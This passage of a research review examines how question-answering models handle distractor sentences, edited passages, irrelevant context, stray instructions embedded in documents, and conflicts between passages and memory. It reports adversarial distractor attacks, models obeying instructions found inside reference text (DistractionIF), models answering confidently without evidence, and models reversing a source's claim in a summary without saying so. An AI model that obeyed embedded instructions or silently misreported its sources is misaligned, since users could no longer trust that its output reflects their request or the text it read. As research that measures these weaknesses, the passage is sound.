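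For questions about passages, Mudrakarta and colleagues studied QANet, an extractive model that Kaushik and Lipton also tested. They asked whether the attributions of a question's words, calculated on the original passage, could predict which AddSent sentences would fool the model.

An initial reading of 100 examples showed two patterns among the distractor sentences that changed the model's answer. Some changed a word to which the model gave little weight, such as replacing "Super" with "Champ". Others supplied an important word from the question that was missing from the passage. For example, one question asked which hotel the Panthers stayed at, but the passage never used the word "hotel". Adding "The Vikings stayed at Chicago hotel" changed the model's answer.

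Distractor sentences tended not to fool the model when they left out a word it relied on. In a question about where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product, "Australia" had a high attribution. A distractor about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand did not fool the model, but one that kept "Australia" did.

They then checked this on 1,000 examples that QANet had answered correctly before the attack. The attacks succeeded 37% of the time when the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective with a high attribution, and 60% of the time when it contained all such words.

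The difference is substantial, but attributions alone only weakly predict whether an attack will succeed. AddSent fooled the model in 508 of the 1,000 cases, so always predicting that the attack would succeed would be right 51% of the time. The published percentages imply that about 400 examples had an important word missing. Predicting that the attack would fail on those and succeed on the rest would be right about 61% of the time.

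Mudrakarta and colleagues also restored the missing words in five distractors that had not misled the model, and the model then answered all five questions incorrectly. In three of these cases, though, they also moved the distractor to the start of the passage, so the restored words may not fully explain those errors.

These results support the explanation that the model matches some of the question's words and overlooks others. They also count against the idea that it ignores the passage, because a distractor sentence can only mislead the model through its keywords if the model is searching the passage for them.

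People can use attributions in the same way. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Trick Me If You Can*, asked trivia enthusiasts to write questions that a computer program would get wrong. As they wrote, they could see the program's guesses and which words had led to them, then reword the clues that gave the answer away. The finished questions looked ordinary to human players, but programs often answered them incorrectly. The programs in this game receive only the question, so none of these errors can come from ignoring a passage.

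### Questions cut to a word or two

Deleting words is a more drastic way to test whether a model needs the whole question. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the least important word from a question for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. Often only a word or two remained. In one SQuAD example, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model still gave its original answer with high confidence.

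No one could tell what the original question was from the word "did" alone. But the procedure searches for the shortest question that keeps the answer, so it shows that such questions exist, not that any two words would keep it. QANet, for instance, scored badly when Kaushik and Lipton paired real passages with random questions. Most SQuAD models had to return some span from the passage, whatever the question. Given so little of the question, a model might reasonably pick the most prominent fact in the passage, which may often be what the original question asked about.

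A fairer test lets the model decline to answer. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) tested models trained on SQuAD 2.0 and NewsQA, which both include unanswerable questions. They swapped names and other words in a question for others of the same kind. For both datasets, they found altered questions to which the model gave the same answer with even higher probability. The swaps are automatic, so some may leave the old answer valid. Still, these models had learned to reject questions the passage couldn't answer, so their errors are harder to excuse than a guess about the question "did" from a model that has to answer.

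### Ordinary edits to Wikipedia

Researchers or their programs made all these changes. Wu and colleagues asked whether models also fail after ordinary edits to passages. Many question-answering datasets use passages from Wikipedia, which keeps every earlier version of its articles. They found the dataset passages in these histories and replaced each one with its next version, keeping only the passages that still contained the reference answers to at least one question.

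These edits had little effect on most questions. The sixteen BERT-type models lost between 0.2% and 1.0% of their F1 on SQuAD, and between 0.4% and 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0. Language models lost between 3% and 5% of their accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and at most 2.4% on HotpotQA. On two other datasets, the results ranged from small gains to losses of about 10%, and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 lost the most.

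To find harder cases, Wu and colleagues collected the edits that had made models of BERT's type fail, and tested newer models on those. The table gives accuracy before and after the edits for six of them:

| Model | SQuAD, 234 selected questions | SQuAD 2.0, 442 selected questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.2 → 85.9 | 80.1 → 75.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.0 → 83.3 | 51.6 → 47.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 92.3 → 81.6 | 80.5 → 74.2 |
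| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 87.6 → 73.9 | 61.3 → 55.4 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 82.1 → 68.4 | 60.0 → 57.0 |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 53.4 → 50.0 | 32.8 → 23.5 |

The newer models took no part in the selection, so their losses show that some passages are harder for very different kinds of model. We can infer little about ordinary edits from the size of the losses, because the selection treated whichever version in each pair caused more failures as the edited one, even if it was the older. The largest loss Wu and colleagues report, 28%, is Falcon's on SQuAD 2.0, where it started from only 32.8%. GPT-4o's loss on SQuAD amounts to 17 questions. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

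Few of the failures occurred because the question had become unanswerable. Human annotators could still answer 86% of 210 examples on which a BERT-type model had gone from right to wrong. Most of the rest were questions with no answer in the passage, which people may also get wrong with the original text.

Where an edit fell mattered more than its type or size, neither of which predicted failure. Among answerable questions, the edit had changed the sentence containing the answer in 65.5% of the failures, compared with 28.5% of the cases in which every model stayed correct. If the models had been ignoring their passages, the location of the edit would have made no difference. Corrections of grammar and style and additions of new material each appeared about as often among the passages that caused errors as among those that didn't.

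In the remaining third of the failures, the edit changed other parts of the passage but left the answer sentence intact. An edit that did change the answer sentence could work like a distractor. One passage listed, in a single sentence, business leaders who had studied at the University of Chicago, including Jon Corzine, a former chief executive of Goldman Sachs. The edited version added more names to that sentence, including Jon Winkelreid, a former chief operating officer of the same bank. When asked which Goldman Sachs CEO was an alumnus, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B both answered "Jon Corzine" with the original passage and "Jon Winkelreid" with the edited one.

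## How do current language models cope with irrelevant text?

Most of the distractors described so far are a sentence or a paragraph long. A language model that answers from search results, or late in a long conversation, may receive thousands of words irrelevant to the question. Usually nobody wrote them to mislead the model, but it still has to find the passage it needs among them.

### NoisyBench

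In *Lost in the Noise* (January 2026), Lee, Jo and colleagues published NoisyBench, a benchmark that measures how well models cope with irrelevant text. They ran seven models from 2025 on each of eleven existing datasets under four conditions. In the first, the model received the task unchanged. In the other three, they added unrelated documents, an unrelated chat history or a hard negative, which is a distractor that resembles the question or a plausible answer. On almost all the datasets, the added text was typically more than 12,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

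Three of the datasets test question answering with retrieved text. Musique and MultihopRAG require the model to combine several facts, and SealQA contains questions for models that use a search engine. Each cell of the table gives the score without distractors, with unrelated documents and with hard negatives:

| Model | SealQA | MultihopRAG | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.6 / 65.1 / 64.0 | 84.0 / 81.0 / 33.0 | 87.3 / 85.0 / 37.4 |
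| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64.4 / 57.2 / 59.2 | 77.0 / 74.0 / 31.0 | 82.0 / 73.7 / 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 60.4 / 51.2 / 41.4 | 70.0 / 41.0 / 63.3 | 80.0 / 69.0 / 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 / 53.4 / 37.6 | 77.0 / 74.0 / 72.4 | 85.0 / 74.0 / 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 54.4 / 50.2 / 41.5 | 65.0 / 60.0 / 28.0 | 75.0 / 64.0 / 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 52.8 / 41.2 / 31.7 | 75.8 / 66.0 / 29.0 | 70.0 / 68.0 / 16.2 |
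| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 36.0 / 32.3 / 21.1 | 73.0 / 71.0 / 26.0 | 60.0 / 45.0 / 8.1 |

Unrelated documents lowered the seven models' average score by 6 to 9 points on each dataset. Hard negatives lowered it by 14 points on SealQA, 34 on MultihopRAG and 40 on Musique. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which had the best scores without distractors, lost about 50 points each on MultihopRAG and Musique but only 1.6 on SealQA.

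Lee and colleagues counted a question as answered if at least one of several attempts was right, which makes these scores more generous than ordinary accuracy. They used eight attempts for datasets that had no such rule of their own. A model with a one in five chance of being right on each attempt would succeed at least once in eight attempts 83% of the time. A score of 33.0 under this rule means that the model got most questions wrong on every attempt.

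### Problems with the hard negatives

The low scores mean little if the added text changes the right answer or replaces the evidence for it. For most of the datasets, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the hard negatives, then checked separately whether they left the question intact and whether they gave away the answer. For the three question-answering sets, Lee and colleagues used hard negatives from the original datasets. Their filtering removed 2.7% of all examples, and they report no human check.

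Some of their published examples should not have passed. One question asks who has won the most Grammys for album of the year. The hard negative added to it includes a comment that Taylor Swift has the most wins, with four, and a later paragraph that credits the engineer Serban Ghenea with five. The text therefore contains the expected answer, whichever of the two that is. The question appears to come from SealQA, and if many of that dataset's hard negatives are like this, they may help a model about as often as they mislead it. That could be one reason Gemini-2.5-Pro lost so little there.

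Another example comes from BBQ, a dataset about social stereotypes. Two parents, Noor and Miguel, refuse to sign a school permission slip, and the question is which of them strictly obeys their husband. The right answer is that there is not enough information. The hard negative adds stories about both families. In one of them, according to the model's written reasoning, Noor listens to her husband and accepts his view. The model answered "Noor", which counts as a failure, but the added text had supplied some of the evidence missing from the original question.

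Lee and colleagues also don't state whether the supporting passages stay in the context alongside the hard negatives. If they don't, a low score reflects missing evidence rather than distraction. They did stay in at least one example, where the model read much of its context and still chose the wrong part. The question asks for the highest city in the state where Dell ranks sixth by revenue, and the right answer is Fort Davis. The model found the sentence that ranks Dell sixth in Texas and noted that the documents gave Fort Davis's elevation. It then went back and forth over documents about Tennessee, Lake Superior and New York, and finally answered "Austin" because it placed Dell's headquarters there.

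The MultihopRAG scores are a further reason for doubt. With hard negatives, five of the models score between 26 and 33, while DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b lose less than seven points. Lee and colleagues ran only these two through the Together AI service, so a difference in set-up might explain the gap. DeepSeek-R1 also did much worse with unrelated documents than with hard negatives, the opposite of what one would expect.

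With hard negatives, the untrained Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 28.0 on MultihopRAG in the main results, but 61.0 in a second set of results that covers models before and after training. On Musique, it scores 22.2 in the main results and 46.5 in the second set. The appendix describes the two as the same model, although the shorter name in the second set may refer to another version. If 61.0 is right, hard negatives lowered this model's MultihopRAG score by only about four points. We can be fairly confident that hard negatives do more harm on average than unrelated text, but not about how much more.

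### The 80% drop

Lee and colleagues summarise their results as a drop of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models. The figure belongs to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest of the seven, and it depends heavily on how they averaged the scores s₁ to s₁₁ from the eleven datasets. They used the harmonic mean, as F1 does:

harmonic mean = 11 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₁₁)

A score close to zero can dominate a harmonic mean because its reciprocal is very large. With hard negatives, the model scored 0.8 on a test of handling retail customers' requests with software tools. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, and all eleven reciprocals add up to only 1.74, so the harmonic mean is 6.3 even though eight of the eleven scores are above 20. The retail test is also scored unusually strictly, because a task counts only if the model completes it on every attempt.

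The ordinary mean of the same eleven scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%. The harmonic mean without the retail test drops 51%. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the published drop is 38%, but the ordinary mean drops 29%. Across all seven models, the published drops range from 30% to 81%, while drops in the ordinary mean range from 21% to 45%.

On the three question-answering datasets alone, the ordinary mean falls by 67% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and by 43% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, so averaging cannot explain the losses in question answering. The main uncertainty about these losses concerns the hard negatives.

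### How much irrelevant text it takes

Gao, Chen and Huang ran a better-controlled test in *The First Drop of Ink* (May 2026). They always kept the passage with the answer and filled the rest of the context, up to 128,000 tokens, with a mixture of two kinds of text. The first was hard distractors, which were Wikipedia passages that a search engine had matched to the question. They used GPT-4o mini to remove any that contained the answer, even in other words. The second was easier to dismiss, either random Wikipedia passages or a few sentences such as "The grass is green" repeated over and over.

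One study tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-Next-80B on four datasets. In most cases, accuracy fell steeply when hard distractors replaced the first tenth of the easier text, and only a little more when they replaced the rest. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, the first tenth caused 58% of the total loss, compared with the 10% expected from an even decline. But a tenth of 128,000 tokens is about a hundred distractor passages, so the result doesn't show that a handful would be enough to cause a steep fall.

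Text that has nothing to do with the question does less harm, at least when the question is simple. In March 2026, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 200 questions each from SQuAD and HotpotQA. They kept a window of up to 256 tokens around the answer and put unrelated text from the same dataset in front of it. The table shows exact match, in per cent, as the context grows:

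| Model and dataset | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SQuAD | 63.5 | 59.0 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, SQuAD | 54.5 | 54.5 | 55.5 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4.1, HotpotQA | 57.5 | 40.5 | 33.0 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, HotpotQA | 50.5 | 32.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |

On SQuAD, GPT-4.1 answered 13 fewer questions correctly with the longest context than with the shortest. GPT-4.1 mini answered 5 fewer, which could easily be chance. On HotpotQA, the losses were 54 and 49 questions. By Dhara and Sheth's figures, the loss on HotpotQA was therefore about four times the loss on SQuAD for GPT-4.1 and about ten times for GPT-4.1 mini, though they describe it as nearly twice.

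They attribute the difference to the need to combine several facts. The way they cut the passages may also contribute. HotpotQA questions draw on more than one document, so a 256-token window around the answer may leave out some of the evidence. The model then has to answer from memory or guess, and every unrelated passage adds another possible wrong answer. The same model might do much better with 2,048 tokens that included all the evidence.

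Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested newer models by putting 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks that come without passages. GPT-5.5's average score changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1, although some individual answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but its scores on the other three hardly changed.

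Made-up words are about the easiest distractor to ignore because they cannot suggest a rival answer. Real documents seem to be harder. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model of that name, describes a test in which factual questions came with documents that did not contain the answer. Scores were 30–40% lower than without any documents, and training on similar examples reduced this loss to 10%. Before that training, the model was not ignoring the documents, since they kept it from giving answers it could otherwise give from memory.

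### Longer reasoning

The models in NoisyBench write out their reasoning before they answer. Lee and colleagues found that the models reasoned at greater length and answered less accurately when the distractor was more similar to the question. The distractor's length did not explain the longer reasoning, since longer distractors went with slightly shorter outputs. More likely, the models used the extra words to examine text that looked relevant.

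Lee and colleagues also generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. Without distractors, longer reasoning was associated with higher accuracy on some datasets, including Musique, and lower accuracy on others. With hard negatives, it was associated with lower accuracy on every dataset they examined.

Because this compares answers to the same question, question difficulty alone can't explain why longer reasoning goes with more errors. But the comparison doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. A model that has already gone wrong may write more because it keeps running into contradictions, as in the Dell example. Testing which came first requires controlling how much the model reasons. When Zhang and colleagues raised the reasoning effort, irrelevant text disturbed individual answers somewhat less. However, their distractors were meaningless, so the model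 had nothing in them to reason about.

Lee and colleagues let models use search and a calculator over several steps. These tools raised scores on the clean tasks, but when distractors were added, the models scored lower with tools than without them. The researchers suggest that the models relied on whatever the tools returned, and that an early mistake based on a distractor carried over into later steps.

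### Attention to distractors

Irrelevant text might cause errors by drawing a model's attention away from the right passage. Lee and colleagues looked for signs of this by giving Qwen3-4B-Thinking simple arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence added, such as one about the probability that a cat weighs 325 grams. The model's attention weights on the irrelevant words were much higher when its answer was wrong than when it was right.

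This is weak evidence about question answering because it comes from one small model doing arithmetic and the direction of causation is unclear. A model whose reasoning has already gone wrong might return to the distractor more often.

Gao and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect such an effect. A model's attention weights always add up to 1, so whatever one piece of text gains, the others lose. They write the share that goes to the passage with the answer as

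attention on the passage = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

Here p is the share of the distractor text that is hard. The attention drawn by the distractor text, relative to the passage, would be a if all of it were easy and b if all of it were hard. The last term, c, covers the question and the instructions.

Suppose hard distractors draw 55 times as much attention as the same amount of easy text, and the context is so long that the other terms in the formula hardly matter. Compared with having no hard distractors, attention on the passage is 84% lower when a tenth of the distractor text is hard and 98% lower when all of it is. Most of the loss comes from the first tenth, and Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in accuracy. However, the formula only describes attention, and a model might still answer correctly with a small share of it on the right passage.

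Stronger evidence comes from changing a model's attention and seeing whether its answers improve. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Intrusion Pathway* with older open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 XL. Putting the sentence "Computers are useful." before the prompt "The capital of Germany is" lowered the raw score for the correct next word, "Berlin", by 1.1. These scores are logarithmic, so the drop cuts the odds of "Berlin" by two-thirds against any word whose score stayed the same.

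They then searched for the attention heads responsible. A head is a unit of the network with its own attention weights, and these models have hundreds. In about ten heads per model, attention to the irrelevant text coincided with weaker support for the right answer. Preventing those heads from attending to the added text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks and kept most of the benefit of helpful context.

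These heads copied information from the irrelevant text, which made related words more likely but did little to suppress the right answer directly. The right answer lost support mainly because the heads contributed less information from the rest of the prompt, which in these tests was the question. If longer contexts work the same way, some errors that look like choosing the wrong passage may also involve giving too little weight to the question.

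### Stray instructions and model size

Larger models generally cope better with misleading facts. Lee and colleagues compared six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that distractors reduced the larger models' performance less, although the two largest, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, performed almost identically.

Su, Xu and colleagues reported the opposite for a different kind of irrelevant text in *The Curse of Helpfulness* (May 2026). Their benchmark, DistractionIF, gives a model a reference text and a task, such as translating the text or extracting names and dates from it. The text contains three stray instructions like those found in real documents, such as an editor's note to revise a paragraph or a leftover "Output as JSON". The model should treat these as part of the text. It passes only if GPT-4o judges that it completed the task, kept the right format and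 followed none of the stray instructions.

Without written reasoning, the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) passed 66.0% of the tests, and the largest (235 billion) passed 37.6%. Reasoning before answering improved all three mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token and include the largest model. It made the other Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters worse.

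The two findings are compatible. Finding the right fact among misleading ones takes reading skill, which improves with model size. Larger models are also better at following instructions, which becomes a weakness when the instruction is part of the material. A model that obeys a leftover note has read its context closely but mistaken part of it for a request from the user. DistractionIF doesn't test question answering, so it doesn't measure how often this mistake causes wrong answers there. Surprisingly, such a small model completed two thirds of these tasks, some of which involve writing code, and GPT-4o may have judged the quality of the work leniently.

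Su and colleagues tried to explain the trend with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. They collected 131 outputs in which the largest model had failed badly, along with correct outputs for the same tasks, and measured the perplexity of each under smaller Qwen3 models. The failed outputs had on average 2.24 times the perplexity of the correct ones for the smallest model, but only 1.30 times for the model with 32 billion parameters. They conclude that larger models distinguish less between doing the task and being distracted from it.

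The narrowing could have other causes. Perplexity tends to fall for all text as models grow but can't go below 1, so the ratio between two perplexities also tends towards 1. In addition, the failed outputs came from the largest Qwen3 model, while the correct ones came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The bigger Qwen3 models may have assigned lower perplexity to the failed outputs because they write like the model that produced those outputs.

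## Do models set the passage aside for what they remember?

Distractors cannot reveal when a model answers from memory, so Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, changed the answer inside the passage. One altered passage on the First World War states that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. A model that still answers "Germany" has not taken its answer from the passage.

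### The substitution test

The test uses questions whose answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number. A program replaces every mention of that answer in the passage with another answer of the same kind, picked at random from the same dataset. The replacement then counts as the right answer.

Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage. With the altered passage, the model could give the original answer, which they took to be a remembered one, or the substitute, or something else. They summarised the outcome as a memorisation ratio:

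memorisation ratio = remembered / (remembered + substituted)

The ratio means little without the number of other answers, which it leaves out. Suppose a model gives the remembered answer to 20 of 100 questions, the substitute to 50 and some other answer to 30. Its ratio is 20/70, or 0.29. A model that gives 2 remembered answers, 5 substitutes and 93 other answers has the same ratio, although it gives the remembered answer a tenth as often.

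A low ratio can also mean the model had no answer to remember, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes. Longpre and colleagues' selection doesn't rule this out, because a model can copy the right answer from the original passage without already knowing it.

### Results for T5

The main model was a T5 trained on Natural Questions. Its share of substitute answers rarely exceeded half, and it gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. Another T5, trained on NewsQA, gave the original answer up to 75% of the time.

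The first model's memorisation ratio depended heavily on whether the answer was in its training data. The ratio was 29.5% on its training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers also occurred in the training data, and 1.5% on new questions with new answers. Much of what this model had memorised was therefore answers from its last round of training rather than general knowledge.

Larger models relied more on memory. On training questions and familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% for a T5 with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. The largest models also had a higher ratio on unfamiliar answers.

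The training passages also mattered. A search component had supplied them, and some did not contain the answer. The ratio rose when Longpre and colleagues used a worse search component and fell when they trained only on passages that contained the answer. A model that often receives passages without the answer in training can do well only by remembering. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found much less memorisation in a model trained to read several passages at once, with a ratio below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA.

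Extractive models, which can only copy from the passage, had ratios close to zero. They still gave neither the substitute nor the original answer to at least 15% of the questions, and to 27% on NewsQA. So an altered passage can cause errors even when memory plays no part. T5 made errors of this kind too. In a sample of 40 of its "other" answers, 47.5% were invented. For example, it answered "the oiled bird" when asked what "El Pollo Loco" means, after "Chile" had replaced "The Crazy Chicken" in the passage.

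Some altered passages were also poor tests. Human readers picked out the expected answer in 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals. Longpre and colleagues made some passages absurd on purpose by replacing a number or date with a name. The memorisation ratio on familiar questions was then at least 83%, but a sensible person might distrust such passages too.

Models seem to follow a passage more often when it is more fluent. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites earlier work in which models followed a passage that contradicted what they remembered 96% of the time when it was written as coherent text. In the paper's own tests, four of the five models almost always followed the passage, regardless of their certainty about the remembered fact.

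### Do the weaknesses coincide?

A model that relies on what it memorized in training might be less affected by distractor text. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* examined this by testing 15 systems on five datasets for several weaknesses at once. It calls a question "known" if the model answers it correctly without a passage.

Each model then received the passage with its answer altered, the passage with misleading words that a search like AddAny had chosen, or an unrelated passage. With an unrelated passage, a consistent model should repeat its closed-book answer. The table shows how often six multiple-choice models did what they should on known questions from SciQ, a set of science questions:

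| Model | Right answer despite misleading words | Altered answer chosen | Closed-book answer kept with unrelated passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 71.4% | 66.3% | 81.4% |
| BERT | 56.5% | 63.1% | 82.8% |
| ALBERT | 55.0% | 69.4% | 80.5% |
| BigBird | 36.7% | 75.2% | 78.9% |
| RoBERTa | 20.0% | 73.4% | 76.6% |
| DistilBERT | 4.0% | 73.0% | 67.9% |

The three models that performed worst with misleading words were the best at following an altered passage. The paper reports this pattern for most of its systems and suggests that such models attend to everything in the context, whether or not it helps. On this dataset, the same three models were also the most likely to stop answering correctly when the passage was unrelated.

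The pattern did not hold on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions. ALBERT was the worst of the six both at resisting misleading words and at following altered passages, while RoBERTa was among the best at both. But these models scored only 23–32% closed-book, and guessing would give about 25%. Most of their "known" questions were probably lucky guesses, so the models had few remembered answers for a passage to contradict.

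The SciQ results also give a rough idea of how much memory contributes. The models failed to choose the altered answer on 25–37% of known questions and 21–30% of unknown ones. Conflict with memory added only 3 to 7 points for each model. Lucky guesses among the known questions may hide part of the effect, but most of these failures must have had another cause. The altered text itself may be one, since a small language model filled in the new answers automatically.

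The results for GPT-4 are much less informative. It scored only 13.4% exact match on SQuAD with the ordinary passage, probably because it answered in whole sentences.

### Answering without evidence

Models can also answer from memory when the passage lacks the answer. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* with PFaithBench, which pairs each of 3,344 questions with two versions of a context, one with enough evidence to answer and one missing a key piece. For the question of when Massachusetts first required children to attend school, for example, one passage mentions "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852" and the other omits the place and the year.

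The prompt told models to answer only from the context and to reply "I don't know" if it was insufficient. Another language model then sorted the replies into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Over-answering is the share of insufficient contexts for which the model answered anyway. Over-abstention is the share of sufficient contexts for which it declined. Strict accuracy requires a right answer with the evidence and an abstention without it. The table gives averages over the benchmark's four sets of questions:

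| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.2% | 9.8% | 50.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 57.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without reasoning | 32.1% | 5.6% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 17.3% | 8.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, without reasoning | 27.9% | 6.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 56.6% | 2.1% | 33.8% |

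Zhang and colleagues report results for 39 models, although twelve of these are reasoning modes of models also tested without reasoning. They count 35 that over-answered more than they over-abstained, but the count from their own averages is 34, still a large majority. All 39 are open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

They suggest that training is partly to blame. Reinforcement learning often rewards right answers and treats "I don't know" as wrong, so a guess can only help. Models trained this way to reason would be more inclined to guess, and reasoning did increase over-answering in ten of the twelve models that Zhang and colleagues tested with and without it. Qwen3.5-9B was the clearest exception, and its reasoning mode had the highest strict accuracy of all.

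The other explanation they propose is memory, which they measured by counting the right answers that models gave without sufficient evidence. These made up between 15% and 41% of the unsupported answers, depending on the model family. One of the four sets uses invented facts, which no model could have remembered, but leaving it out would raise the highest share only to about 54%. In most families, then, most unsupported answers were wrong. Some of the wrong answers may come from faulty memory, so the count could miss part of memory's contribution.

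Some correct answers given without sufficient context may not come from memory. In the multi-hop set, where a question needs facts from several passages, the insufficient version replaces only one passage, and the remaining text may still suggest the answer. After training that made Llama-3.1-8B answer almost everything, it was right on 52.8% of the insufficient multi-hop contexts but only 12.7% of those from SQuAD. Better recall of multi-hop facts is unlikely to explain this gap.

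The set with invented facts is closer to the substitution test. Llama-3.1-70B gave the expected answer to 85.5% of the questions when the passage was true. When the passage was fictional, it gave the fictional answer to 30.3% of the same questions, abstained on 18.6%, and gave some other answer to 51%, compared with 7% other answers when the passage was true. None of the 39 models gave the fictional answer more than 54.2% of the time.

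The questions were the same, so the most likely cause is that the passages contradicted what the models had learned. Many of the other answers were presumably the real-world ones, but the scoring does not separate these from other mistakes. These models seem to follow false passages far less often than the ones in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. It is unclear why, but the difference may come from the passages or from PFaithBench's explicit option to abstain.

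### Does training change how much a model relies on its passage?

Training can make a model rely more on its memory even when every training example includes a passage. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that Goyal and colleagues (2024) found this when the model could already answer many of the training questions. The model can then answer correctly without using the passage, and training reinforces this. This resembles what happened to T5 when its training passages were useless, except that here the passages are useful but unnecessary.

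Ordinary instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out users' requests, may have a similar effect because too few of the requests depend on supplied text. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that such requests were rare in three widely different tuning datasets. Marking them during training improved the models' performance on tasks that required using supplied text.

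Later stages of training can make models less likely to report a claim faithfully when it contradicts their beliefs. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) had models summarise pairs of documents that differed only in whether the central claim matched the model's beliefs, and measured how much more often each model reported the matching claim faithfully. For Tulu-3 70B, the difference was 4.2 percentage points after training on example answers and 31.2 points after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

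On documents about sensitive topics, the share of that model's summaries that reversed the claim without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Models showed little difference on subjective questions, where they had no strong prior answer. The result may apply less to ordinary factual questions, because the task was summarising and many of the claims were of a kind that safety training targets, such as health misinformation. But the models had clearly used the text they misreported, since a summary has to draw on its source to state the opposite.

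### Training without names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to prevent models from forming these memories. They replaced names in the training text with labels such as "PERSON184". Each name had the same label throughout a document but a different one in other documents. A model can then learn how sentences work without learning facts about particular people or places. At test time, a program replaces the names in the question and passage with labels, then puts the names back into the answer.

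They trained pairs of models from scratch, ranging from 135 million to 3 billion parameters, that differed only in this treatment. The models trained without names fell almost to chance on closed-book factual questions but did slightly better than their counterparts when given a passage. The largest training run, on 20 billion tokens, raised accuracy on SQuAD from 49.8% to 56.7% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

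The gains were larger when the model had to work from search results. With 10 billion training tokens, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 44.9% on Natural Questions and from 52.8% to 63.4% on TriviaQA. The model also abstained more often, on 19% of Natural Questions items instead of 11%.

This is good evidence that a model can read without stored facts about names, but weaker evidence that memory limited the ordinary models. The labels may also make the task easier by marking each name as a possible answer, and Cohen and colleagues trained every model on each benchmark before testing it. The models are very small by current standards, and a full-size version would have to give up much of the knowledge that makes a language model useful.

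### The mix of answering and abstaining

Zhang and colleagues tested a less drastic change, which was to vary the examples in a short round of reinforcement learning. With sufficient evidence, a model earned a point for a right answer and lost one for abstaining. Without it, the model earned a point for abstaining and lost one for answering. The table shows what happened to Llama-3.1-8B on questions from SQuAD as the share of examples with sufficient evidence increased:

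| Training examples with sufficient evidence | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 45.4% | 6.0% | 39.5% |
| 0% | 2.2% | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 9.6% | 15.0% | 65.1% |
| 50% | 13.3% | 10.5% | 73.4% |
| 75% | 34.5% | 3.0% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

A model trained only to abstain stopped giving right answers, and one trained only to answer stopped abstaining. The other two models in this experiment also did best when trained on a roughly even mix of the two.

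An even mix of answerable and unanswerable questions is not enough if the two kinds come from different datasets. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on multi-hop questions with sufficient evidence and SQuAD questions without it. The model then answered 63% of the unanswerable multi-hop questions and refused 62% of the answerable SQuAD questions. When they swapped the datasets, the model refused 96% of the answerable multi-hop questions and answered 83% of the unanswerable SQuAD questions.

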